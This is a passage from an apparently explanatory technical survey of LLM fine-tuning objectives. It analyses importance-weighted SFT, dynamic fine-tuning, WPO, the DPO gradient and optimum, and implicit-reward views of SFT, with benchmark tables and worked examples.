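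In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) put importance weights on the comparisons that train a reward model. They prove a bound on the resulting error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Such errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting a largest weight of 145 would take roughly 21,000 times as much data.

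The usual remedies are clipping, which caps the ratios, and smoothing, which pulls them toward 1. For example, smoothing by multiplying the logarithm of the weight by 0.1 turns 145 into 1.6. The lower bound still holds with either remedy, because it holds for any positive q that stays fixed during the step, but it becomes less tight. With enough smoothing, the method becomes plain SFT again.

### Importance-weighted SFT in practice

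Qin and Springenberg tested their method, iw-SFT, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with s1.1K, a set of 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces. They limited the token ratios to between 0.2 and 1.8 and applied the factor of 0.1 described above. The baselines are published results for SFT on the same data. One of them also uses "budget forcing", which inserts the word "Wait" to extend the model's reasoning. The benchmarks are AIME, a high school math competition; MATH-500, an easier set of math problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

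| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| SFT | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| SFT with budget forcing | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per response | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain over SFT is three more correct answers, which could easily be luck. The link to the theory is also loose. A different model wrote the traces, and Qin and Springenberg had no access to its parameters, so they used the starting model in place of μ. Their importance weights therefore compare a trace's current probability with its probability before training, instead of its probability under the model that wrote it.

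The robot experiments are closer to the derivation because they estimated μ by imitating the whole dataset, including failures. Importance weights raised the score of SFT with quality grades from 66.2 to 75.8 on a simulated two-legged walker, but only from 84.9 to 85.0 on the hopper and from 39.3 to 40.9 on the half-cheetah. On data from expert policies, the weights made almost no difference. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot had few complete demonstrations to learn from, the score rose from 58.2 to 61.8, a gain within the variation between training runs.

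### Dynamic fine-tuning

A simpler method drops μ altogether. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by rewriting the SFT gradient for a demonstration y* as an average over the model's own responses:

∇log π(y* | x) = E_π[ (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

The symbol 1[y = y*] is one if the response is an exact copy of the demonstration and zero otherwise. The expression has the form of a policy gradient with a reward of 1/π for an exact copy, so a demonstration with a probability of 1% has a reward of 100. Wu and colleagues blame this hidden reward for unstable training and poor generalization. Their dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, treated as a constant. *InfoSFT* (2026) describes the result as an effective reward of 1 for every demonstration.

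The diagnosis is less convincing than the algebra. A model would produce the 1% demonstration only once in 100 samples, so a reward of 100 gives an ordinary SFT step on average, and SFT doesn't sample from the model anyway. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) shows that for a token of probability p, the gradient of SFT's loss with respect to the token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − p, which never exceeds one. DFT multiplies this by p.

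| Current probability of the token | SFT's push | DFT's push |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

So DFT mostly stops the model from learning tokens to which it assigns low probability. That helps if those tokens are quirks of the demonstrator, and hurts if they contain the new knowledge. *PriFT* (2026) reports a feedback loop in which DFT quickly pushes many likely tokens toward a probability of one, while many unlikely tokens stay near zero.

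DFT also has a different optimum from SFT. Since π∇log π equals ∇π, DFT raises the probability of the demonstrations, while SFT raises their log-probability. If 73 of 100 demonstrations give the scattering answer and 27 give the ocean answer, SFT settles at 73% for scattering and DFT moves toward 100%. DFT keeps the numerator of the importance weight and leaves out the denominator, which amounts to assuming that μ was uniform. That was the mistake in the slot-machine example with the left-leaning player, where DFT would also end up always pulling the left arm.

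Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked math solutions and averaged their accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

These are big gains for a one-line change. However, the models answered at temperature 1, so they drew each token from their unmodified probabilities. DFT concentrates those probabilities, which reduces random mistakes in that setting. A lower temperature may therefore give some of the same gain without DFT.

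### Anchored, proximal and self-weighted variants

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that DFT fits the importance-weighted bound for a particular choice of q. They also find that nothing in DFT stops the model from drifting away from where it started. Their anchored version adds a small KL penalty for this drift. They trained LLaMA 2 7B on medical exam questions and Qwen2.5 7B on math.

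| Task and number of examples | Before training | SFT | DFT | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 10,000 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Medical, 100,000 | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| Math, 10,000 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| Math, 30,000 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| Math, 100,000 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |

With 10,000 medical examples, DFT left the model worse than it was before training. Adding a KL penalty to plain SFT didn't help either (31.0), so the penalty seems to matter only in combination with DFT's weights. The medical result fits the idea that DFT is bad at teaching unfamiliar facts, though it recovered with 100,000 examples, which shows that enough repetition can make up for this. In controlled synthetic tests, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that DFT can beat SFT when the data are too hard for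 the size of the dataset, but that it is limited in how well it can fit very complex data.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The method stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. In a test that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long math solutions, clipping did little for math but preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions. The average math score was 47.0, compared with 48.0 for SFT. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model scored 73.9 before training, 54.4 after SFT and 73.0 after the proximal version. Adding a warm-up phase of ordinary SFT raised the math score to 48.2 but lowered the IFEval score to 55.1, so clipping no longer protects instruction following if ordinary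 SFT has already changed the model.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has nearly the opposite emphasis to DFT. It lets the model attempt each problem twice and weights the expert's solution by one minus the success rate, so problems the model fails both times get full weight and problems it solves both times get none. On a 1.7B Qwen3 model, SFT lowered the MATH-500 score from 56.4 to 52.2, while the self-weighted version raised it to 57.4. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 59.4. On the 0.6B model, the self-weighted version tied with SFT at 24.2, far below GRPO's 36.2.

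Opposite weightings can both beat SFT because one depends on how reliably the model solves the problem and the other on the probability the model assigns to the expert's wording. A model may solve a problem reliably in its own way and still assign the expert's wording low probability, in which case both methods give the expert's solution less weight. Neither method ever uses a weight above one, so both also change the model less than SFT does, as a lower learning rate would.

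Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *GFT* while testing one of their own. The table gives averages over the six math tests they report.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | Anchored | Proximal | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 40.4 | 37.8 |

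The anchored version beats DFT on only one of the three models and is worse than plain SFT on the other two, which contradicts the claim by Zhu, Su and colleagues that it is consistently superior. DFT still beats SFT, but by one to three points instead of eight to fourteen. Most of the discrepancy comes from the SFT scores. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 1.5B model trained with DFT scored 38.1 in Wu and colleagues' experiment and 36.4 in this one. Trained with SFT, it scored 18.8 in their experiment and 31.3 in this one. Even the untrained model scored higher here, 30.2 against 19.4, so the two groups probably generated answers differently. These results are roughly what we would expect if DFT's large advantage came partly from concentrated probabilities, but nobody has isolated that effect in these comparisons.

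### Weighting whole preference pairs

DPO also trains on old data, and *WPO* (2024) applies a similar idea to it. Imagine drawing two responses from the current model, keeping them only if the dataset already contains a verdict on that pair, and running DPO on what remains. The chance of drawing a given pair is proportional to the product of its two probabilities. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) skips the drawing and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by this product:

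w = π(y_c | x) · π(y_r | x)

Ackermann and colleagues object that this doesn't properly correct for off-policy data. The correct weight divides each probability by μ's probability for the same response. Without the division, a response that μ favors counts too much, because it already appears more often in the dataset. WPO's weights are right only if μ was uniform, which no fine-tuned language model is. Ackermann and colleagues accept that the shortcut is reasonable when nobody knows which policy produced the data.

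The error matters less here than in SFT. A pair's weight is the same whichever response won, so it doesn't change the best prediction for that pair. If 73 of 100 judges prefer the scattering answer, weighted and unweighted DPO both fit 73%. A model flexible enough to fit every pair would reach the same target policy with any positive weights. The weights matter when the model can't fit every pair or training stops early, because some pairs then have to take priority.

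The measured effect is small and inconsistent. WPO beat DPO in only three of the six settings in Ackermann and colleagues' results table, although they write that it consistently improves on DPO in their experiments. On summarization, WPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 47.0% for a 1B model, compared with 43.7% for DPO, and 64.5% for a 2.8B model, compared with 64.8%. On a chatbot task, WPO lost to DPO on both models tested. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, found no consistent gain in speech synthesis. With real recordings as the chosen responses and β = 0.1, the word error rate of one model rose from 3.9% to 4.6% with DPO and to 4.8% with WPO. At β = 0.01, it rose to 30% with DPO and 26% with WPO.

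Correct weights are also hard to use at full strength. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights on the reward model's training pairs to the power 0.001, which would turn a weight of 145 into 1.005. Their full method retrains the reward model with these weights partway through reinforcement learning and also moves the reference model for the KL penalty. In a single-run test on summaries, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving only the reference model raised this to 67.5%, adding one round of reweighting raised it to 68.6%, and a second round raised it to 71.7%.

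### What weights can't supply

Suppose there is a third answer to the sky question, better than the other two, that μ writes once in a million responses. A dataset of 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of containing it. If the answer is missing, the weighted sum has no term for it, so reweighting can't make up for its absence. If it is present, its importance weight could approach a million as the model improves, and that single example would dominate the sum. The theory requires μ to give every response some probability. Language models always do, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, but this does little to prevent either problem in a finite dataset.

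A model can still generalize to answers it hasn't seen, because it uses the same parameters for all answers. But the weights don't determine which unseen answers should become more likely. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) makes this point about single tokens: reweighting changes how strongly the model imitates the token in the data, but doesn't specify how to distribute the remaining probability.

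Gan and colleagues' method, group fine-tuning, changes the data as well as the weights. For each problem, it compares the expert's solution with three from a stronger model and four from the model being trained, and it gives below-average solutions negative weights. Its average scores on the three models in the table above were 54.9, 61.8 and 41.3, higher than those of any of the reweighting methods. Without the stronger model's solutions, the DeepSeekMath score fell to 39.1, below that of plain SFT.

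Positive weights also can't reverse the push toward a demonstrated token, and extra data alone wouldn't change that. As *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes, they can only make this push weaker or stronger, and reversing it takes a negative weight.

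## Is DPO's update a weighted supervised update?

In DPO, negative weights come from the rejected responses, and differentiating the loss shows how large they are.

### The gradient

Write u_c for the chosen response's log-ratio, log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)), and u_r for the rejected response's. Let Δ be the gap between them, u_c − u_r. The DPO loss for a pair is then −log σ(βΔ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference model never changes, so training moves the parameters in the direction

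−∇L_DPO = βσ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)]

Each gradient in the brackets is the direction of an SFT step. A DPO step is therefore an SFT step on the chosen response minus an SFT step on the rejected one, both scaled by the same weight, βσ(−βΔ). So DPO's update is a weighted supervised update, but only if weights can be negative and depend on the pair.

Here is the weight for four pairs with β = 0.1.

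| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| −2 | −12 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| +5 | −5 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| −12 | −2 | 1.313 | 0.073 |

The top row is the start of training. In the second row the loss has fallen by more than half, although both responses have become less likely: the chosen one has 14% of its original probability and the rejected one has 0.0006%. The loss is the same in the third row, where the chosen response has become much more likely. Only the gap matters, and as Vu and colleagues point out, it can grow even while the chosen response loses probability. (A later section covers how often this happens.)

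DPO weights each pair of responses as a unit. Suppose the chosen response still has its original probability. If the rejected response's log-ratio is −10, the pair's weight is 0.027. If it is +10, the weight is 0.073. Assigning one weight to each response couldn't reproduce this, because the same chosen response may appear in both pairs.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write DPO as two SFT terms with opposite signs. They recompute the weight at every step but treat it as a constant when differentiating. This version has the same gradient as the DPO loss, so a programmer could implement DPO using only the SFT loss and signed weights recomputed for each batch.

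They also used the split to measure how much each term moved a 2.8B Pythia model, during training, toward the responses it would eventually give. On prompts like those in training, the chosen term accounted for most of the movement. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen term contributed more at first, but the rejected term contributed more later in training. A method that dropped the negative weights would therefore lose some of this movement, at least on unfamiliar prompts.

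### Why the weights shrink

DPO avoids the unbounded loss that fixed signed weights cause on fixed data, because its weight shrinks as the gap grows. Take the sky question with β = 1 and a single verdict for the scattering answer. If the weight stayed at its starting value of 0.5, the gap would reach 5 after 10 steps of unit size and 10 after 20 steps. With DPO's actual weight, the gap takes about 150 steps to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. The gap still has no limit, but the model's probability for the scattering answer approaches 100% very slowly.

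DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, up to a maximum of β. This may not be a good idea, since some of those pairs may be mislabeled or too hard to learn. *FocalPO* (2025) instead gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

β has two jobs in this formula. It sets how far the model should eventually move, and it also multiplies every step. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) notes that the weight at the start is β/2, so lowering β to let the model move further also makes its first steps smaller. (Adam and similar optimizers rescale gradients, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor.)

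Because the two SFT steps have equal and opposite weights, they cancel exactly on any opening words the two responses share, which the model predicts from the same context. DPO therefore trains only on the text from the point where the responses diverge, while SFT on the chosen response would train on the whole response.

### Weights in the rest of the family

The update in most variants of DPO also reduces to a weighted SFT step on each response. In the table, n_c and n_r are the lengths in tokens of the chosen and rejected responses.

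| Method | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βΔ) | −βσ(−βΔ) |
| IPO | 1/β − 2Δ | −(1/β − 2Δ) |
| KTO | λ_D · β · k(u_c) | −λ_U · β · k(u_r) |
| SimPO | (β/n_c) · σ(γ − M) | −(β/n_r) · σ(γ − M) |
| ORPO | (1/n_c) · (1 + λs/(1 − p_c)) | −(1/n_r) · λs/(1 − p_r) |

**IPO** (identity preference optimization) replaces the sigmoid with a squared error. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the IPO loss as (Δ − 1/(2β))², so the target for the gap Δ is 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the target is 5 and the weight on the chosen response starts at 10. Above the target, this weight is negative. At a gap of 10 it is −10, so IPO pushes the chosen response down and the rejected one up. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) writes the DPO and IPO gradients in one form, where they differ only in this weight.

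The size of IPO's weight depends on the form of the loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses (βΔ − 1)², which at β = 0.1 has a target gap of 10 and a starting weight of 0.2. Comparing β across methods, or even across papers, is therefore risky.

**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs only a label of good or bad for each response. In the table, k(u) is σ(β(u − z₀)) · σ(β(z₀ − u)), z₀ is a reference point, and λ_D and λ_U set the importance of good and bad examples. With β = 0.1, both λ's at 1 and z₀ at 0, the starting weights are +0.025 for a good response and −0.025 for a bad one. At log-ratios of −2 and −12, they are +0.025 and −0.018. KTO comes closest to ordinary weighted SFT with signed weights, because a response's weight doesn't depend on a paired response, although it does depend on z₀, which all the examples share. The function k is largest when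 u equals z₀ and falls off on both sides, so KTO gives little weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong.

**SimPO** (simple preference optimization) has no reference model. M is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, and γ is the margin that M should exceed. *SimPO* (2024) shows in its gradient analysis that each SFT step is also divided by the response's length. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the chosen one gets twice the weight. The steps on a shared opening then no longer cancel, and the model learns to imitate that opening.

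Adding the margin γ raises every weight, but proportionally more for well-ranked pairs. A pair with M = −1 has 2.7 times the weight of a pair with M = 1 without the margin, and 1.8 times with γ = 1. This fits *FocalPO*'s observation that margin terms reduce the emphasis on misranked pairs, if "reduce" means relative to other pairs.

**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term to plain SFT. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the loss, and *GPO* (2025) defines p as the geometric average of a response's token probabilities. The preference term compares the two responses' odds, p/(1 − p), and s is the rejected response's share of their sum. If both responses have p = 0.5 and the same length, and λ = 0.1, the weight on the chosen response is 11 times the size of the weight on the rejected one, so ORPO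 is mostly SFT at that setting.

Adding an SFT term to DPO can produce a similar imbalance. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that this raises the weight on the chosen response without changing the weight on the rejected one. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead adjusts the rejected side, giving each rejected token its own factor between 0 and 1 to avoid penalizing tokens that didn't cause the rejection.

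### The policy at the minimum

A weighted update gives the direction of each step but not the policy they lead to. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the policy that minimizes DPO's loss is the target policy. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find the minimum by assuming instead that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the chosen from a distribution C and the rejected from a distribution R.

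Their proof sets a functional derivative to zero, but there is a shorter route. Take any two answers, a and b. The dataset has a chosen over b with frequency C(a)R(b), and b chosen over a with frequency C(b)R(a). Logistic loss is lowest when the predicted odds match the observed odds, so the margin between the answers should satisfy

β(u_a − u_b) = log( C(a)R(b) / (C(b)R(a)) ) = log(C(a)/R(a)) − log(C(b)/R(b))

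Setting βu_a = log(C(a)/R(a)) plus a constant satisfies this for every pair of answers at once. Since u_a is the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model, the minimum is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (C(y | x) / R(y | x))^(1/β)

Under DPO, an answer gains probability if it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, even if it is rare overall. SFT on the chosen responses ignores the rejected ones and converges to the distribution of the chosen ones.

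Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: bad, medium and good.

| | Bad | Medium | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chosen responses | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Rejected responses | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Chosen/rejected | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| After SFT on chosen | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After DPO, β = 10 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After DPO, β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
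| After DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.0000000006 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The good answer makes up only 10% of the chosen responses because whoever wrote the responses rarely produced it. SFT on the chosen responses lowers the good answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.10 and makes the bad answer more likely. DPO at β = 1 instead raises the good answer's probability to 0.57, because it was chosen four times as often as it was rejected.

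SFT with only positive weights could reach the same policy as DPO's minimum, even though DPO's updates have negative weights. At β = 1, that minimum is C · π_ref/R, rescaled to add up to one, which is what SFT on the chosen responses gives if each response has the weight π_ref/R. In this example the weights are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 36. At β = 0.1, the good answer would need almost five billion times the weight of the bad one. Computing the weights requires R, which can only be estimated from the rejected responses.

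Independence is a strong assumption. It is plausible if the chosen responses come from human writers and the rejected ones from a model. It fails if a judge compares two responses and labels the winner, because whether a response wins then depends on its opponent. In the sky example, suppose every pair has one answer of each kind and the scattering answer wins 73% of the time. With β = 1, the density-ratio formula gives the scattering answer a probability of 83%, but the loss is actually minimized at the target policy's 64%. The formula counts the same evidence twice, since every win for one answer is also a loss for the other.

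### Why real training stops short

Pan and colleagues note that β is often between 0.03 and 0.1, so the exponent 1/β is between 10 and 33. An exponent of 10 turns a 10% error in the ratio C/R into a factor of 2.6. In a real dataset, almost every response appears only once, so its ratio is infinite if it was chosen and zero if it was rejected. Taken literally, the formula would give all the probability to responses that happened to win their single comparison.

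Trained models don't look like this, because training ends long before the minimum. Developers pass over the data only a few times, with small steps. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.0000005 as the usual learning rate for DPO, a fortieth of the usual rate for SFT. The model also uses shared parameters for different responses, so it can't easily give one response a huge log-ratio without also changing the log-ratios of near-copies.

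Stopping early can give a policy that favors a different answer from the final one. At the start, every pair has the same weight, so the average push on an answer is proportional to C − R. This *difference* is 0.225 for the medium answer and 0.075 for the good one, although the good answer has the higher *ratio*. Suppose the model has a separate logit for each answer, and we run gradient descent on the average loss with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1. The good answer's probability falls from 30% to about 14% over roughly the first 450 steps, and a model stopped at step 500 would mostly give the medium answer. The good answer gets back to 30% after about 1,100 steps and passes 50% after about 1,500. At the minimum of the loss, the model would almost always give the good answer.

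This example also shows the limits of Pan and colleagues' rule that a DPO step makes an answer more likely if it wins more often in the data than the current model predicts. The good answer wins 80% of the time (counting a comparison with an identical answer as half a win) and the untrained model predicts 50%, yet the answer's probability falls. The rule holds for the answer's logit, which rises. But the medium answer's logit rises faster, and because the probabilities must add up to one, this lowers the good answer's probability.

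RLHF applies a KL penalty at every step to keep the model close to the reference model. In DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi stress, the KL constraint applies only at the optimum. Before then, how far the model moves depends on the step size and when training stops.

### SFT as implicit reward learning

Two papers argue that SFT and preference optimization are the same kind of learning, a broader claim than one about the form of the update. Wang, Cheng and colleagues argue that SFT learns an implicit reward, as DPO does. They derive this at the token level, but the steps are easier to follow for whole responses.

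Start with demonstrations from a distribution E. Look for the policy that is closest to E while staying near the reference model, by minimizing D_f(π ‖ E) + β D(π ‖ π_ref). Here D_f is an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence and total variation. Each member comes from a function f, and each f has a convex conjugate, f*(t) = max_u (ut − f(u)). Conjugates allow us to rewrite the search for a policy as a search for a reward r that maximizes

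E_E[ −f*(−r) ] − V(r)

where V(r) is the best KL-penalized reward that any policy could achieve, or β log Z in the notation of the DPO derivation. Wang and colleagues choose total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and take its conjugate to be f*(t) = t. The objective becomes E_E[r] − V(r). Substituting the implicit reward, r = β log(π/π_ref) + V(r), makes V(r) cancel and leaves β E_E[log π] plus a constant. That is SFT.

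The argument fails at the conjugate. Wang and colleagues take their conjugates from Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, whose table gives the conjugate for total variation as t only when t lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Nowozin and colleagues say that the objective has to respect this range. Wang and colleagues put no bound on the reward, and adding the bound changes the result substantially. Suppose every demonstration for the sky question is the scattering answer, the reference model gives it 40% of the time, and β = 1. Rewards between −1/2 and 1/2 can differ by at most 1, so the policy that minimizes the total variation objective gives the scattering answer 64% of the time, while SFT raises that to 100%.

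If f*(t) = t for every t, then f(u) must be zero at u = 1 and infinite everywhere else. The divergence is then infinite unless the policy matches the demonstrations exactly. So SFT is a special case of this framework, but it uses a hard requirement to copy E rather than total variation. This also explains why, as Wang and colleagues noticed, the KL penalty has no effect on SFT's gradient. If the policy must equal E, a penalty for leaving the reference model can't change the solution.

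This correction doesn't affect the broader conclusion that SFT and DPO both search a space of policies and the rewards for which those policies are optimal. But the same is true of every training method, because any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for some reward, namely β log(π/π_ref). The important difference is which reward a method finds. In the three-answer example with β = 1, SFT on the chosen responses ranks the answers in reverse, with implicit rewards of 0.41 for the bad answer, 0.18 for the medium one and −1.10 for the good one. DPO's implicit rewards for the same answers are −1.44, −0.27 and 0.64, which is the correct order.

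Because SFT has no working KL penalty in their theory, Wang and colleagues also suggest lowering its learning rate to keep the model near its starting point. With a lower rate during SFT, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for an 8B Llama 3 model and from 15.6% to 21.5% for a 7B Mistral model. The advice seems useful, but not in every case. With SimPO in place of DPO, Mistral's score on Arena-Hard fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. A lower learning rate could help for many reasons, so these results don't test the derivation.

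They also tried losses from other f-divergences. The loss from Pearson's χ² amounts to SFT with each demonstration weighted by about 1 − r/2, so a demonstration counts for less as its implicit reward r grows. With this loss, Llama did slightly worse after SFT but slightly better after DPO (20.1% compared with 19.4%).

An experiment in Wang and colleagues' appendix is harder to reconcile with the view that SFT and DPO are closely related. They split the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between the two kinds of training. The length-controlled win rate was 8.1% after the first DPO stage and fell to 4.6% after the next SFT stage. The second DPO stage raised it to 11.9% and the third to 13.3%, but the SFT stages that followed lowered it to 4.8% and 5.1%. The last DPO stage left it at 5.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting. The SFT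 and DPO stages also used different datasets, so the data may account for some of the conflict.

### RLHF as imitation of the chosen responses

In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that RLHF and DPO imitate the distribution of chosen responses, as SFT on those responses does. In their account, the methods differ because SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence and RLHF minimizes the reverse.

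They begin with a policy of the form π_ref · exp(r)/Z and fit the reward r by imitation of the chosen responses. For one example, the loss is

−r(y_c) + log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y))

So far this is SFT, and the best policy is C. The sum covers every possible response, so Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model with a distribution that gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of one half each. Up to an additive constant, the loss becomes −log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r)), the Bradley-Terry loss for training a reward model. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward.

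The replacement can change the resulting policy, and it accounts for the whole difference between SFT and DPO in the three-answer example. With the original sum, the policy ends at C, which gives the good answer a probability of 0.10. With the replacement, the best reward is log(C/R), and the policy gives the good answer a probability of 0.57.

The shortcut is harmless if the rejected response is an independent draw from the reference model, because then R equals π_ref and π_ref · C/R is just C. Xiao and colleagues make this assumption later in the paper, when they treat the rejected responses as samples from the reference model. But in the setup they describe, the reference model writes both responses and a judge picks one, so the rejected responses are worse than typical samples. In the sky question, the rewards are 2 and 1, and the reference model gives the scattering answer 40% of the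 time. Under this setup, the scattering answer makes up 51% of the chosen responses, so a model that imitated them perfectly would give it 51% of the time. RLHF and DPO at β = 1 would train the model to give it 64% of the time.

β causes another problem. Xiao and colleagues state their main result for β = 1, but they also derive the DPO loss with β left free. Their own formula for the optimum divides the reward by β, and following it through makes β cancel, which leaves DPO at β = 1 only. At other values the minimum isn't C, even if the rejected responses do come from the reference model. In the three-answer example with R = π_ref and β = 0.1, DPO would give the bad answer 79% of the time, while the chosen responses contain it 30% of the time.

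Xiao and colleagues used the same line of thought to derive a new method, direct imitation learning (DIL). Its default loss gives the chosen response a weight of π/π_ref and the rejected response a weight of −(π/π_ref)². Each weight depends only on its own response, not on the pair, so this is signed weighted SFT. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DPO lowered an 8B Llama 3 model's score from 46.3 to 38.7, and DIL raised it to 49.0. With GPT-4 as the judge, DIL's summaries of Reddit posts beat the dataset's chosen summaries 60% of the time, compared with 58% for DPO's. These results support DIL as a method, but they don't show that DPO is imitation.

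One version of DIL is the same on average as SFT on the chosen responses if the rejected responses come from the reference model. Its loss gives every chosen response a weight of 1, as SFT does, and adds π/π_ref for the rejected response. Under that condition, the average of π/π_ref is Σ_y π(y | x), which is always 1, so the added term has no gradient on average. The term does have an effect with the actual rejected responses in the three-answer example, where the model ends at 9% bad, 60% medium and 30% good. SFT would end at 30% bad, 60% medium and 10% good.

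## When does DPO reduce to imitating the chosen responses?

DPO reduces to imitating the chosen responses when the rejected responses are fresh samples from the model being trained and every pair has the same weight, because the rejected term in the update then averages to zero. In practice, DPO never meets both conditions for long, but several setups come close.

### Two samples and a judge

Suppose the reference model writes both responses to every prompt and a judge picks the winner. At the start of training every pair has the weight β/2, so the average DPO step is

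(β/2) · ( E[∇log π(y_c)] − E[∇log π(y_r)] )

Neither average is zero by itself, because the judge has separated the better samples from the worse ones. But the winner and the loser together are just two ordinary samples from the model, so

E[∇log π(y_c)] + E[∇log π(y_r)] = 0

The average gradient of log π over the rejected responses is the negative of the average over the chosen ones, so the DPO step becomes β E[∇log π(y_c)], which is β times an SFT step on the chosen responses. This argument doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, and it holds even if the judge is biased or inconsistent.

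In the sky question, the reference model gives the scattering answer 40% of the time, and that answer makes up 51% of the winners and 29% of the losers. Imitating the winners pushes θ up by 0.11 on average, and training against the losers pushes it up by another 0.11. The DPO step is half of this total, multiplied by β.

The rejected responses do reduce the noise. When both samples give the same answer, DPO doesn't change the model, while SFT still trains it to imitate that answer. In this example, the DPO step has only 43% of the variance of the matching SFT step, so the rejected response works like the baseline in a policy gradient.

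The equality holds only for the first step. After that, the saved responses no longer come from the current model, and the pairs' weights begin to differ. When SFT on the winners stops, at 51%, the average DPO step with β = 1 is still about half its original size, so DPO continues toward the target policy. To keep the equality, developers would have to draw new pairs and reset the reference model after every step. Training would then be a policy gradient whose reward is a response's chance of beating another sample.

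Even the first step fails with some common ways of building datasets. If developers sample eight responses and keep only the best and the worst, the middling ones are missing, so the kept responses together aren't distributed like ordinary samples from the model. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect, because the responses then come from a sharper distribution than the model's own.

### Self-play fine-tuning

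Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) pairs each demonstration with the model's own attempt, so it doesn't need a judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the DPO loss, with the model from the start of the round as the reference. The newly trained model then generates the rejected responses for the next round. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as adversarial imitation that recovers a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

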